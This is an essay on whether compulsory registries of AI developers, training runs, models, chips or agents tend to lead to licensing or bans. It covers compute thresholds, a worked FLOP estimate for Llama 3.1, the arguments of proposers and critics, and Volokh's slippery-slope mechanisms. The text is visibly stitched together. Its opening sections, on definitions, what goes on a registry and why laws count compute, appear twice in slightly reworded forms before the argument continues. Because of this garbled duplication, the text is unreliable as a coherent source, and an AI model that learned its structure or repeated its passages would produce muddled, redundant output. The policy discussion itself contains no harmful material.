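# Does mandatory registration of AI training compute or frontier models lead to later restrictions?

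## What is an AI registry, and who says it leads to restrictions?

An AI registry is an official list of AI systems, or of the companies and machines behind them, and registration is required by law. Governments have long kept such lists for companies, medicines and dangerous chemicals, but registries for AI are new. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) starts its account with New York City, where a 2019 mayoral order required city agencies to list the algorithmic tools they used in decisions affecting the public. China then set up a filing system for public-facing algorithms, the European Union passed a law requiring a database of high-risk systems, and New York State has since passed a law requiring large developers to register.

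Most of these duties are small. A company gives its name, a contact address and some description of the system. The argument is mostly about whether a government that has a list of AI developers will eventually restrict what they may build.

### Registration, reporting and licensing

Registration is a duty to enter oneself, a model, a training run or a piece of hardware on a government list, and the government has no discretion to refuse the entry. The registry is both the list and the office that keeps it. Reporting is a duty to send the government specified information, once or repeatedly, whether or not anyone keeps a standing list. Licensing differs from registration because the activity needs prior approval, which the government may refuse or later withdraw.

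A statute's name is a poor guide to whether it requires registration or licensing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulators do not clearly distinguish the two, and that some "registration" regimes work more like licensing. Under American securities law, for example, a company registers its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Commission can revoke the registration, and the public can then no longer trade the stock. Guha and colleagues also point out that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to meet that it amounts to a licence or a ban for everyone who cannot pay.

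So it is safer to sort rules by what they do. One scale, from no control to the tightest, has five levels.

| Level | What the law does | What that would mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Imposes no duty | It trains and releases a model and tells no one |
| 1 | Requires registration or reporting | It files its name and the model's size with a ministry |
| 2 | Adds duties of conduct | It must also arrange audits, or secure the model against theft |
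| 3 | Requires a licence | It must wait for a permit, which the ministry may refuse or withdraw |
| 4 | Caps, bans or confiscates | It may not train above a set size, or officials seize its chips |

A restriction is a move to level 3 or 4. A move to level 2 is an added duty, which can be costly but leaves the company free to go ahead once it has complied. The distinction matters because a critic who counts every new audit rule as a restriction will see registries leading to restrictions everywhere, while a supporter who counts only outright bans will find almost no cases.

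Laws often combine several levels of the scale and do not have to move up it one level at a time. Guha and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration requires every manufacturer of medical devices to register and list its products, while some riskier devices also need approval before sale. If a legislature enacts both requirements together, registration has not led to the approval requirement in any meaningful sense.

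### What goes on the list

Legislators can choose among four kinds of thing to register, the first of which is the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company itself, with the law triggered, for instance, by its yearly spending on AI research. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), so a registry of developers would be very short.

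A law can also cover the training run, the often months-long computing job in which a model learns from data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report ongoing or planned training above a certain size. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes a variant in which data centre operators do the reporting and check who their customers are.

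A registry could also cover finished models. A finished model is, in practice, its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. No serious proposal requires companies to hand over the weights. The registry would hold a description of the model, including its size and known capabilities, and the developer would keep the weights.

Finally, a registry can cover chips, individually or in computing clusters. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for an international non-profit body to keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* covers a paper that suggests a global registry with a unique identifier for each chip. The Chip Security Act, a milder proposal that has been before Congress, would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. According to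 CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft leaves out consumer hardware and postpones more invasive mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance, until after a feasibility study.

Registration proposals now also cover AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses several such schemes, including a tiered one by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give each agent an identifier, and a fuller tier would record who is responsible for it.

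### Why the laws count arithmetic

A registry of models needs a rule for which models belong on it. Legislators have used training compute as a proxy for danger, because nobody can yet measure danger in a way that a court could apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Biden's order used 10^26, and so did California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

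*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, sets out the practical case for counting operations in detail. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, following fairly regular statistical relationships called scaling laws. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and an outsider can check it afterwards against hardware and billing records. Training with the most compute is so expensive that a high threshold would not cover universities and small firms.

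The estimate itself takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word-fragments it reads in training. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

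6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to bring it under Biden's order. The model is therefore subject to a duty under the European law but would have fallen outside the American order, because the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

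*The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind notable models between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, which is the gap in time between the two thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models without anybody voting for it. A critic might fairly call this creep, though it extends level 1 to more companies without moving anyone to level 3. Lawmakers have tried to limit it, for example by letting the European Commission adjust the figure or, in the Californian bill, by adding a condition that the compute must have cost over $100 million.

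Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by spending more compute on each question after training. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and compute used to generate synthetic training data. The EU does count compute used for synthetic data, so the six-times formula gives only a lower bound under its rules. Guha and colleagues add that better algorithms give small models abilities that once required large ones.

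A compute threshold can trigger any level of control, and I think this is its most relevant property for the question of what registries lead to.

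## What is an AI registry, and who says it leads to restrictions?

An AI registry is an official list of AI systems, or of the companies and machines behind them, with registration required by law. Governments have long kept similar lists of companies, medicines and dangerous chemicals, but AI registries are new. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) starts its account with New York City, where a 2019 mayoral order made city agencies list the algorithmic tools they used in decisions affecting the public. China then set up a filing system for public-facing algorithms, the European Union passed a law requiring a database of high-risk systems, and New York State has since passed a law requiring large developers to register.

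Most of these duties only require a company to give its name, a contact address and some description of the system. The argument is mostly about whether a government that has a list of AI developers will eventually restrict what they may build.

### Registration, reporting and licensing

Registration is a duty to enter oneself, a model, a training run or a piece of hardware on a government list, where the government has no discretion to refuse the entry. A registry is both the list and the office that keeps it. Reporting is a duty to send the government specified information, once or repeatedly, whether or not anyone keeps a standing list. Licensing requires approval before the activity begins, and the government may refuse that approval or withdraw it later.

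A statute's own label is a poor guide to whether it requires registration or licensing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, note that regulators do not clearly distinguish the two and that some "registration" regimes work more like licensing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, mention in passing an example from American securities law, where the Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration and so, in effect, stop the public from trading its stock. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to meet that it amounts to a licence, or a ban, for those who cannot afford it.

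So it is safer to sort rules by what they do. One scale, from no control to the tightest, has five levels.

| Level | What the law does | What that would mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Imposes no duty | It trains and releases a model and tells no one |
| 1 | Requires registration or reporting | It files its name and the model's size with a ministry |
| 2 | Adds duties of conduct | It must also arrange audits, or secure the model against theft |
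| 3 | Requires a licence | It must wait for a permit, which the ministry may refuse or withdraw |
| 4 | Caps, bans or confiscates | It may not train above a set size, or officials seize its chips |

A restriction is a move to level 3 or 4. A move to level 2 adds a duty, which can be costly but leaves the company free to go ahead once it has complied. Registration will appear to lead to restrictions very often if a critic counts every new audit rule as one, but almost never if a supporter counts only outright bans.

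Laws can skip levels of the scale, and they often cover several at once. Guha and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to register and list their products, while riskier devices can also need approval before sale. When a legislature enacts listing and approval requirements together, the listing requirement has not led to the approval requirement in any meaningful sense.

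### What goes on the list

Legislators can choose among four kinds of thing to register, and the simplest is the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company itself, with yearly spending on AI research as one possible trigger. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), so a list of developers would be very short.

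A law can also cover the training run, the computing job, often months long, in which a model learns from data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report ongoing or planned training above a certain size. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes a variant in which data centre operators do the reporting and check who their customers are. It also lists enforcement tools, from fines to ending a run or confiscating the chips.

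A finished model is, in practice, its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that the developer keep the weights and the registry hold only a description of the model.

Finally, a registry can cover chips, either individually or in computing clusters. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines an international non-profit body that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* covers a paper that suggests a global registry with a unique identifier for each chip. The Chip Security Act, an American bill on verifying where advanced chips are, is a related but milder measure. According to CSIS's *The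 Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft leaves out consumer hardware and defers more invasive mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance, until after a feasibility study and a review.

Registration proposals now extend to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses several schemes for registering them. In one, by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, basic registration gives each agent an identifier, and a fuller tier records its function and who is responsible for it.

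### Why the laws count arithmetic

A registry of models needs a rule for which models belong on it. Lawmakers would like to single out dangerous models, but researchers have no agreed measure of danger that a court could apply, so lawmakers have used training compute instead. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Biden's order used 10^26, as did California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

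*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives practical reasons for counting the operations used in training. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, following fairly regular statistical relationships that researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and an outsider can check it afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours a cloud provider billed. The largest training runs also cost so much that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

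The estimate itself takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the correction takes about four more. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

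6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens for Biden's order to cover it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind notable models between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, which is the gap in time between the two thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models without a new vote. A critic might fairly call this creep, but it spreads level 1 to more companies, and nobody has moved to level 3. Lawmakers have tried to limit the spread by letting the European Commission adjust the figure or, in the Californian bill, by covering only models whose compute also cost over $100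 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by spending more computation on each question after training. A small version released with it, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold. They also ask whether the compute total should include work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or compute used to generate synthetic training data. The EU counts compute used for synthetic data, so the six-times formula can give too low a total for European purposes.

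Compute thresholds can be used for any level of control, which may matter more to whether registries lead to restrictions. One American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register in advance and run benchmark tests, and developers of higher-compute models to get a permit. Other proposals add a cap above which almost nobody may train a model. A government that measures compute for a registry can use the same measurements for a permit system or a cap.

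### What the proposers expect to follow

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a registry in July 2023, when governments knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about the leading models. Developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The registry would impose no other substantive requirements "at this point".

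The proposed registry's enforcement is stricter than its contents suggest. The proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so a bank or hospital would have to ask its supplier for proof of registration. The penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would include, at a minimum, removal from the registry. A company that lost its entry would therefore lose its lawful customers, just as if it had lost a licence. The proposal still belongs on level 1, because officials could remove an entry only for a bad filing. But much depends on how they interpret "inadequate". If they called a description of capabilities inadequate until the developer ran more tests, they would be deciding when the model may go on sale.

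The authors leave open what should follow registration. They write that disclosure and auditing might be enough. Where the public wants licensing, for example of models that help manage the power grid, they call registration "an important foundational step".

Anderljung and colleagues published in the same month and ranged more widely. They name three building blocks for frontier regulation: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms that make developers comply. Licensing appears under the third, as one option among several, and they would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They suggest that governments could work on standards and visibility at once, while they attach conditions to the harsher tools: mature tests, expert staff,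 and care that the rules do not entrench the companies already on top. So there is a sequence in the plan, but evidence of danger, rather than the existence of a list, is supposed to move a government along it. (Information from the registry would presumably be part of that evidence.)

McKernon and colleagues go furthest in separating the registry from later restrictions. Under their proposal, developers would register models before deployment, review their entries twice a year and pay fines based on a share of turnover if they failed to comply. Users would have to check that a model was registered. They recommend keeping mandatory standards and licensing out of the registry, and they deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They also suggest that early information could let a government step in lightly before a problem grows and requires heavier rules.

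The rest of the page weakens this denial. Just below it is a list of things a registry could make possible, including licensing systems, tiered access to the most powerful models and mandatory off-switches. The preceding pages mention development pauses in extreme cases, and elsewhere the paper states that a registry is primarily there to support future regulation. The paper leaves licensing out on the grounds that safety tests and standards are too immature to base a licence on, and that licensing now would provoke the industry. The first objection will no longer apply once the tests and standards improve. Still, a registry could serve many purposes without committing anyone to the most restrictive ones, and the paper says throughout that any further rule should wait for evidence of need.

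Hadfield co-wrote all three proposals, the third with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, so they are not independent of one another. Cuéllar also co-wrote the much more sceptical essay by Guha and colleagues, so the two camps overlap. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which comes from outside this group and circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the same expectation more bluntly. It concludes that a chip registry would help to enforce export controls and would "lay the groundwork for future compute regulations".

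### What the critics object to

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, comes closest among critics to saying that registries turn into restrictions. In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a government review of AI models before their public release, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an advanced ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) responded that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked", citing China as proof. By his account, Beijing's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after a product's release, but it became a licensing regime when regulators started to withhold approval from models whose safety or ideology did not satisfy them.

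That is a serious claim about a registry, but in Washington Loesel wants to stop a review before release, which is at or near level 3 from the first day. His main worry is that an administration that can keep a company from earning revenue can extract concessions. Today it might demand a guard against cyber weapons, and under a later president it might demand an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. This worry doesn't apply to a filing duty if officials cannot refuse the filing, though the Chinese case, if he describes it correctly, shows how officials can gain the power to refuse.

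Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* in the same month and on the same occasion. He objects to prior approval and does not discuss registries. He argues that models are closer to speech than to drugs, that developers work in months while a safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years, that foreign open-weight models would still be available, and that requiring permission makes technical decisions political. The comparison with speech has some legal support. Mark and Scher (2025), who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, examine model licensing in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a proposal that is legally vulnerable under the First Amendment and other parts of American law.

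Both men would rather see companies voluntarily give their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department. So neither minds the government knowing a great deal about frontier models, provided that companies volunteer the information and the government has no veto. But Castro writes that the important question is what happens after the government gains access, and he suggests that it might use its contracts with AI companies to constrain them without passing any rule. Giving the government information could then lead to control without formal licensing.

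Other writers criticize registration itself, but on different grounds. Guha and colleagues doubt that the entry criteria would track risk, and they expect problems with volume, evasion and coordination between agencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers based on models, but not to duties on large developers. The CAIS Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act, a hardware-tracking bill, and set out to rebut critics who call the bill a second Clipper Chip, after the 1990s encryption device with a government backdoor. These critics fear what the tracking mechanism itself could do more than what a later Congress might add to it.

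In these sources, the plainest statements that a registry would prepare the way for licensing come from people who want the registry. Those statements are good evidence of what these people intend but weak evidence of what would happen, since plans of this kind often stall after the first step, and people who already favour strict rules might have obtained them without a registry.

### Three claims under one sentence

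"Registration leads to restriction" can mean at least three things, and evidence that would establish one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is only that restrictions come after registries. Proving it requires two dates, a check that both rules concern the same activity in the same country, and a time limit. Without a limit the claim is close to empty, because over a century legislators will tighten some rule about nearly any technology that matters. Loesel's account of China, taken at face value, establishes one case.

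A stronger claim is that registries predict restrictions, so that a technology with a registry is more likely to meet a licence or a ban than a comparable one without:

P(restriction | registry) > P(restriction | no registry)

To show that registration leads to restrictions, we need to count not only the registries that were followed by restrictions, but also those that weren't, which are rarely written about, and the restrictions that had no registry before them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments registered 20 risky technologies and licensed or banned 8 of them within 20 years. If they also licensed or banned 8 of 20 similar technologies that never had a registry, registration would not predict restriction.

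The third claim is that registries cause restrictions. This means that without the registry, but with the same technology, dangers and politics, the restriction would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all. Even a strong statistical link is not enough to show this, because a common cause can produce both. For example, a frightening accident may lead a country to create a registry one year and pass a licensing law five years later, even if the registry had no influence on the law. Showing causation would require evidence that the registry contributed to the restriction, for instance that officials used it to find the people they then restricted, or that legislators chose licensing because the registry had made it easy. It would also require a comparison case in which the same scare occurred but no registry existed. Registries could also prevent harsher restrictions if early information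 lets a government act lightly and so avoid a ban, as McKernon and colleagues hope.

Opposing a registry solely to prevent licensing makes sense only if registries help cause licensing. If they only predict it, blocking the registry removes a warning sign but leaves the causes of licensing in place.

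## How could a registry make later restrictions more likely, or less?

A registry can help cause a licence or a ban only if it changes something that legislators, voters or judges respond to. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh tried to list what such a first step could change. His running example is the claim that registering guns (decision A) leads to confiscating them (decision B). He calls it a slippery slope whenever A materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, even if a clear line separates the two.

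Someone who supports registration but opposes confiscation can draw a line between them, but he also has to predict where his fellow citizens will draw it. Frederick Schauer made the same point in *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the leading law review article on the subject before Volokh's, and warned that people exaggerate many slippery slope claims. Such a claim needs to rest on a prediction about what people will do, not only on what is theoretically possible. The Incidental Economist, a blog that discusses Schauer's article, gives the example of the federal taxing power, which in theory lets Congress tax incomes at 100 per cent. Nobody has an incentive to do that, so the theoretical possibility is no reason to expect it.

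Volokh describes six routes from gun registration to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to carry out. He adds that other routes may be more plausible for other subjects, so each needs to be checked separately for AI.

### Cheaper enforcement

A government that doesn't know who owns guns can confiscate them only by searching every home, relying on informers or putting up with low compliance. Once owners have registered, the police can go straight to those who haven't handed their guns in. This saves money, and it also saves political trouble, because the searches no longer enrage people who own no guns. In the United States it removes a legal obstacle too. The Fourth Amendment forbids searching every house in a town, but a magistrate may accept a registration entry as probable cause to search one. (Volokh concedes that some judges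 would not, since an owner may have moved the gun since registering it.)

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a legislature of 100 members is considering a ban on training AI models above a certain size. Each member votes for the ban if they value it at more than the cost of enforcing it. Enforcement costs 10 without a registry, because inspectors would first have to find the developers, and 6 with one.

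| Members | Value they put on the ban | Vote if enforcement costs 10 | Vote if enforcement costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12 | For | For |
| 20 | 8 | Against | For |
| 45 | 3 | Against | Against |

The registry raises support from 35 per cent to 55 per cent, and the ban passes even though nobody's values have changed. The 20 members in the middle row always valued the ban at 8, and they voted against it before the registry only because it cost more than that.

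The effect disappears if the middle group values the ban at 5 instead of 8, because a cost of 6 is still too much for them. It also disappears if the government already knows whom it would regulate, because enforcement then costs about 6 even without a registry, and the ban has its 55 votes either way. This is probably close to true for the companies that train the largest models, since there are only a handful in the United States and they advertise their products. The government is less likely to know who owns a few hundred chips. After a restriction has passed, one could check which sources the inspectors used. If they relied on company websites and customs records and did not use the registry, it did not lower their costs.

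Volokh's hypothetical example about street cameras shows why people who want only a modest measure should worry. Suppose 20 per cent of voters oppose cameras altogether, 20 per cent want cameras but no face recognition or stored recordings, and 60 per cent want the full system, but 30 per cent of each group of supporters find the cameras too expensive. The full system would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while the modest version would get 56 per cent and pass. A few years later, with the cameras already up, the upgrade costs nothing extra, so all of the 60 per cent vote for it. The 14 per cent who voted for only modest cameras have made possible the system they liked least. The equivalent in AI is someone who wants the government to know about large models but doesn't want it to be able to stop them.

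Running a registry could also make later licensing cheaper, because staff would already have some of the skills it requires. After five years, they would know how to count training compute and spot a misleading filing. But a failed registry could make licensing less likely. Volokh notes that voters may become more sceptical of a larger programme if the first is a total failure, and five years of late and useless filings would be a reason to doubt that the same ministry could handle licensing.

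Governments can also find new uses for data they already hold. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar whom Volokh quotes, pointed out that once a government has paid for a database, each further use only has to justify its own small extra cost. Officials introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, then found it tempting to use them for many more purposes. Bert-Jaap Koops studied this pattern in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021). He reserves the term "function creep" for a change that transforms a data system's proper purpose imperceptibly and is therefore open to challenge. An AI registry might begin as a list of people to call in an emergency and later be shared with export-control officers. Sharing the list would not in itself be a restriction on the scale used here, but it would become part of one if an officer used the list to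 decide who gets a permit.

### When people ignore the first rule

A registry can also create demand for a harsher rule if it fails. Some voters would prefer no law, but want any law that does exist to be obeyed. Volokh works out the consequences for a ban on marijuana. The example below uses his hypothetical percentages, but replaces the weakly enforced ban with a weakly enforced registry and the strict ban with a licence.

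| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No rule | Registry | Licence |
| 20% | No rule | Licence | Registry |
| 20% | Registry | No rule | Licence |
| 10% | Registry | Licence | No rule |
| 10% | Licence | No rule | Registry |
| 30% | Licence | Registry | No rule |

Volokh assumes that any change needs 55 per cent support, because legislatures have built-in obstacles to change. A proposal to move directly from no rule to a licence gets 50 per cent and fails. A registry gets 60 per cent and passes. If developers then ignore the registry, a proposal to replace it with a licence also gets 60 per cent, because it gains the 20 per cent who wanted no rule but won't tolerate one that is ignored. Repealing the licence would get only 50 per cent, so it stays.

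Volokh had once missed this mechanism himself. In a newspaper article, he defended cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, under a scheme that fined the driver, not the car's owner. Readers replied that drivers would hide their faces with floppy hats and sunglasses, and that the public would then demand a law making the owner pay no matter who was driving. He didn't mind that result, but admitted he should have warned readers who would.

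An AI registry could lead to further restrictions if developers evaded it, either by training a large model without registering or by splitting the work between two companies so that each stayed below the threshold. Legislators might then require data centres to check their customers, and later forbid them to start a large job without a permit. But this would require enough evasion for voters to notice, and a large company with a legal department will probably just file the form. Registries of chips or AI agents would cover many more owners and create more opportunities for evasion. If nearly everyone complies and the legislature introduces licensing anyway, it must have had a reason other than evasion.

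Volokh finds halfway rules similarly unstable when they seem unfair or are tiresome to administer. For instance, a compute threshold might require one company to register but exempt a rival that trained a more capable model on less compute. The registered company would complain, and lawmakers could respond by abolishing the registry or widening it, though widening it would not in itself be a restriction.

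### What voters get used to

Most people have no firm view on how governments should treat large AI models and little time to form one, so they may reasonably take current law as evidence of what is sensible. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote but assumes it is dangerous because Congress banned it and presumably asked some experts. Similarly, a voter who hears that developers must register with the government may conclude that building a large model is a privilege the government grants and so could refuse.

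Some evidence suggests that laws affect opinion this way. Volokh cites Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza's *The Scar of Race* (1993), which reported that support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. That is a large effect for one piece of information, though an answer given a minute later isn't a settled opinion. Volokh conjectures that the effect is stronger where a subject seems complex, few people feel strongly about it and the public trusts the legal system. AI certainly seems complex, but it is more doubtful that the public trusts its legislators to understand it.

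A registry's effect also depends on which reason for the law people remember. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court let the police collect the numbers a person dialled without first getting a warrant, partly because customers knew that telephone companies recorded those numbers for billing and other business purposes. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, both sides mostly accepted the telephone decision and argued about how far it extended. Hardly anyone mentioned the billing argument, which did not fit the internet. A legislature might create an AI registry so that officials know whom to call in an emergency, and a later generation might remember only that the government keeps control of large models.

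Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the contracting survey with questions about AI. They would tell half the sample that their country requires developers to register, then ask everyone for their views on licensing. If both halves gave the same answers, the registry would probably not be changing many people's minds.

A law can also grow without anyone approving of the result. Voters save their attention for big proposals, journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh amendment, and moderate people don't like to look fanatical about a detail. An AI registry could change in steps like these:

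1. Developers file a form within a month of releasing a model.
2. They file it a month before release instead.
3. The ministry may send questions, and the developer has to answer them.
4. The developer may not release the model until the ministry accepts the answers.

The fourth step is in effect a licence, even if the statute calls it something else. Inattention to small changes is a better explanation for how voters behave than for how AI companies do, since their lobbyists can be expected to read every amendment. Volokh notes that gradual change sometimes meets more resistance, because people who hate any tax increase may be easier to defeat once, over an increase of 20 percentage points, than ten times, over increases of two points each. Inattention to small changes also can't explain licensing that arrives in a single well-publicised bill.

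Vague words make this kind of drift easier. Schauer thought that a slippery slope required either imprecise language or limited comprehension. Volokh disagrees, because a cheaper ban is more attractive however precisely the law defines it. One of the slippery slopes that Rizzo and Whitman describe in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) is "sorites with precedent". In the sorites, an ancient puzzle, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, the heap disappears. Precedent adds a duty to treat similar cases alike, so a series of tiny differences can lead to a decision that nobody would have accepted at the start.

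Rizzo and Whitman also argue that keeping to one theory of what makes cases similar can break such a chain, because it leaves officials less room to drift. An orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because of its shape, but it doesn't follow that an orange resembles a cigar. A compute threshold is a number, so it leaves little to argue about. The penalty for "inadequate" disclosure in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal depends on a much vaguer term, and officials might demand one more safety test this year and another the next, each very like the last. A checklist of what a complete filing contains would mostly prevent this.

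### Who gains strength

A first step can change the size of the groups that fight over the next one. Volokh imagines an electorate in which half the voters own guns. Of the owners, 80 per cent oppose a handgun ban, and so do 25 per cent of the others. Then the legislature requires expensive safety classes for new buyers, and over the years the owners' share falls to 40 per cent. Opposition to the ban changes as follows:

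before: (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 25%) = 52.5%

after: (0.4 × 80%) + (0.6 × 25%) = 47%

The ban now has a majority, although owners and non-owners think exactly what they thought before.

AI developers are too few to matter as voters, so any similar effect would have to come through money and organisation. If registration were expensive enough to drive out start-ups, fewer companies would be left to oppose a licensing requirement, and the survivors might welcome one that kept newcomers out. Registration that required only a name and a contact address would not drive anyone out. Volokh also expects the people who enforce a law to favour broadening it. The director of a registry would testify before committees, ask for a larger budget and have a professional interest in gaining the power to act on a worrying entry. If the number of developers keeps growing while the registry stays small and never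 asks for new powers, this mechanism isn't at work.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government expanded in wars and depressions and afterwards shrank again, but not all the way back. Volokh cites the book when discussing wartime rent control, a temporary measure that created a group of beneficiaries with a reason to keep it. With AI, a serious accident might lead a government to halt large training runs for six months, and the power to halt them might outlast the emergency. Officials could use a registry to deliver the order, but the accident would be the main cause of the restriction, and it could happen just as easily in a country without a registry. Emergency powers that lapsed on schedule would be evidence against this pattern.

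Winning one vote can also make the next easier to win, because legislators don't know how powerful a lobby is and treat the last vote as a clue. In May 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, on checks for gun buyers, against the wishes of the National Rifle Association. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the association's "stranglehold" on Congress had been broken. If his colleagues believed him, they had less to fear from voting for the next gun law. But any momentum from the Brady vote was not enough in October, when the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill, and the gun lobby celebrated its recovery.

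A registry would build political momentum for later restrictions only if its passage was a defeat for someone. If it passed despite an all-out campaign by the large AI developers, legislators would learn that they could safely defy those developers. They would learn much less if the developers had supported it. Volokh suggests that a compromise that gives both sides something reduces the risk, since nobody looks like the clear winner.

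### How registration could prevent a restriction

Volokh says that a first step can also make the next one less likely, but he spends only a few sentences on this possibility. The mechanisms that make later restrictions less likely deserve as much attention as those that make them more likely, because both act on the same legislators.

Information from a registry can lower the value people put on a ban. In the invented legislature, that value depends on how dangerous the members think large models are. Suppose the registry collects details of capabilities and accidents, and after two years the record is mostly unremarkable. If every member now values the ban at 3 points less, the 20 members in the middle put it at 5, below the enforcement cost of 6, and support falls back to 35 per cent. The fall in value cancels out the effect of the lower enforcement cost that the registry made possible.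 If the value falls by 7 points instead, nobody votes for the ban.

Filings can change legislators' views of the risk only if they contain something about risk and somebody reads them. They could reveal that the danger is greater than people thought, which would raise support for a ban for a reason that some of its opponents might accept. Volokh warns that people often credit a new law with whatever good news follows it, so a period without accidents might persuade some legislators that AI is safe and others that registration is working and needs extending. To tell whether the filings made a difference, one would have to look at what legislators who changed their minds said about them.

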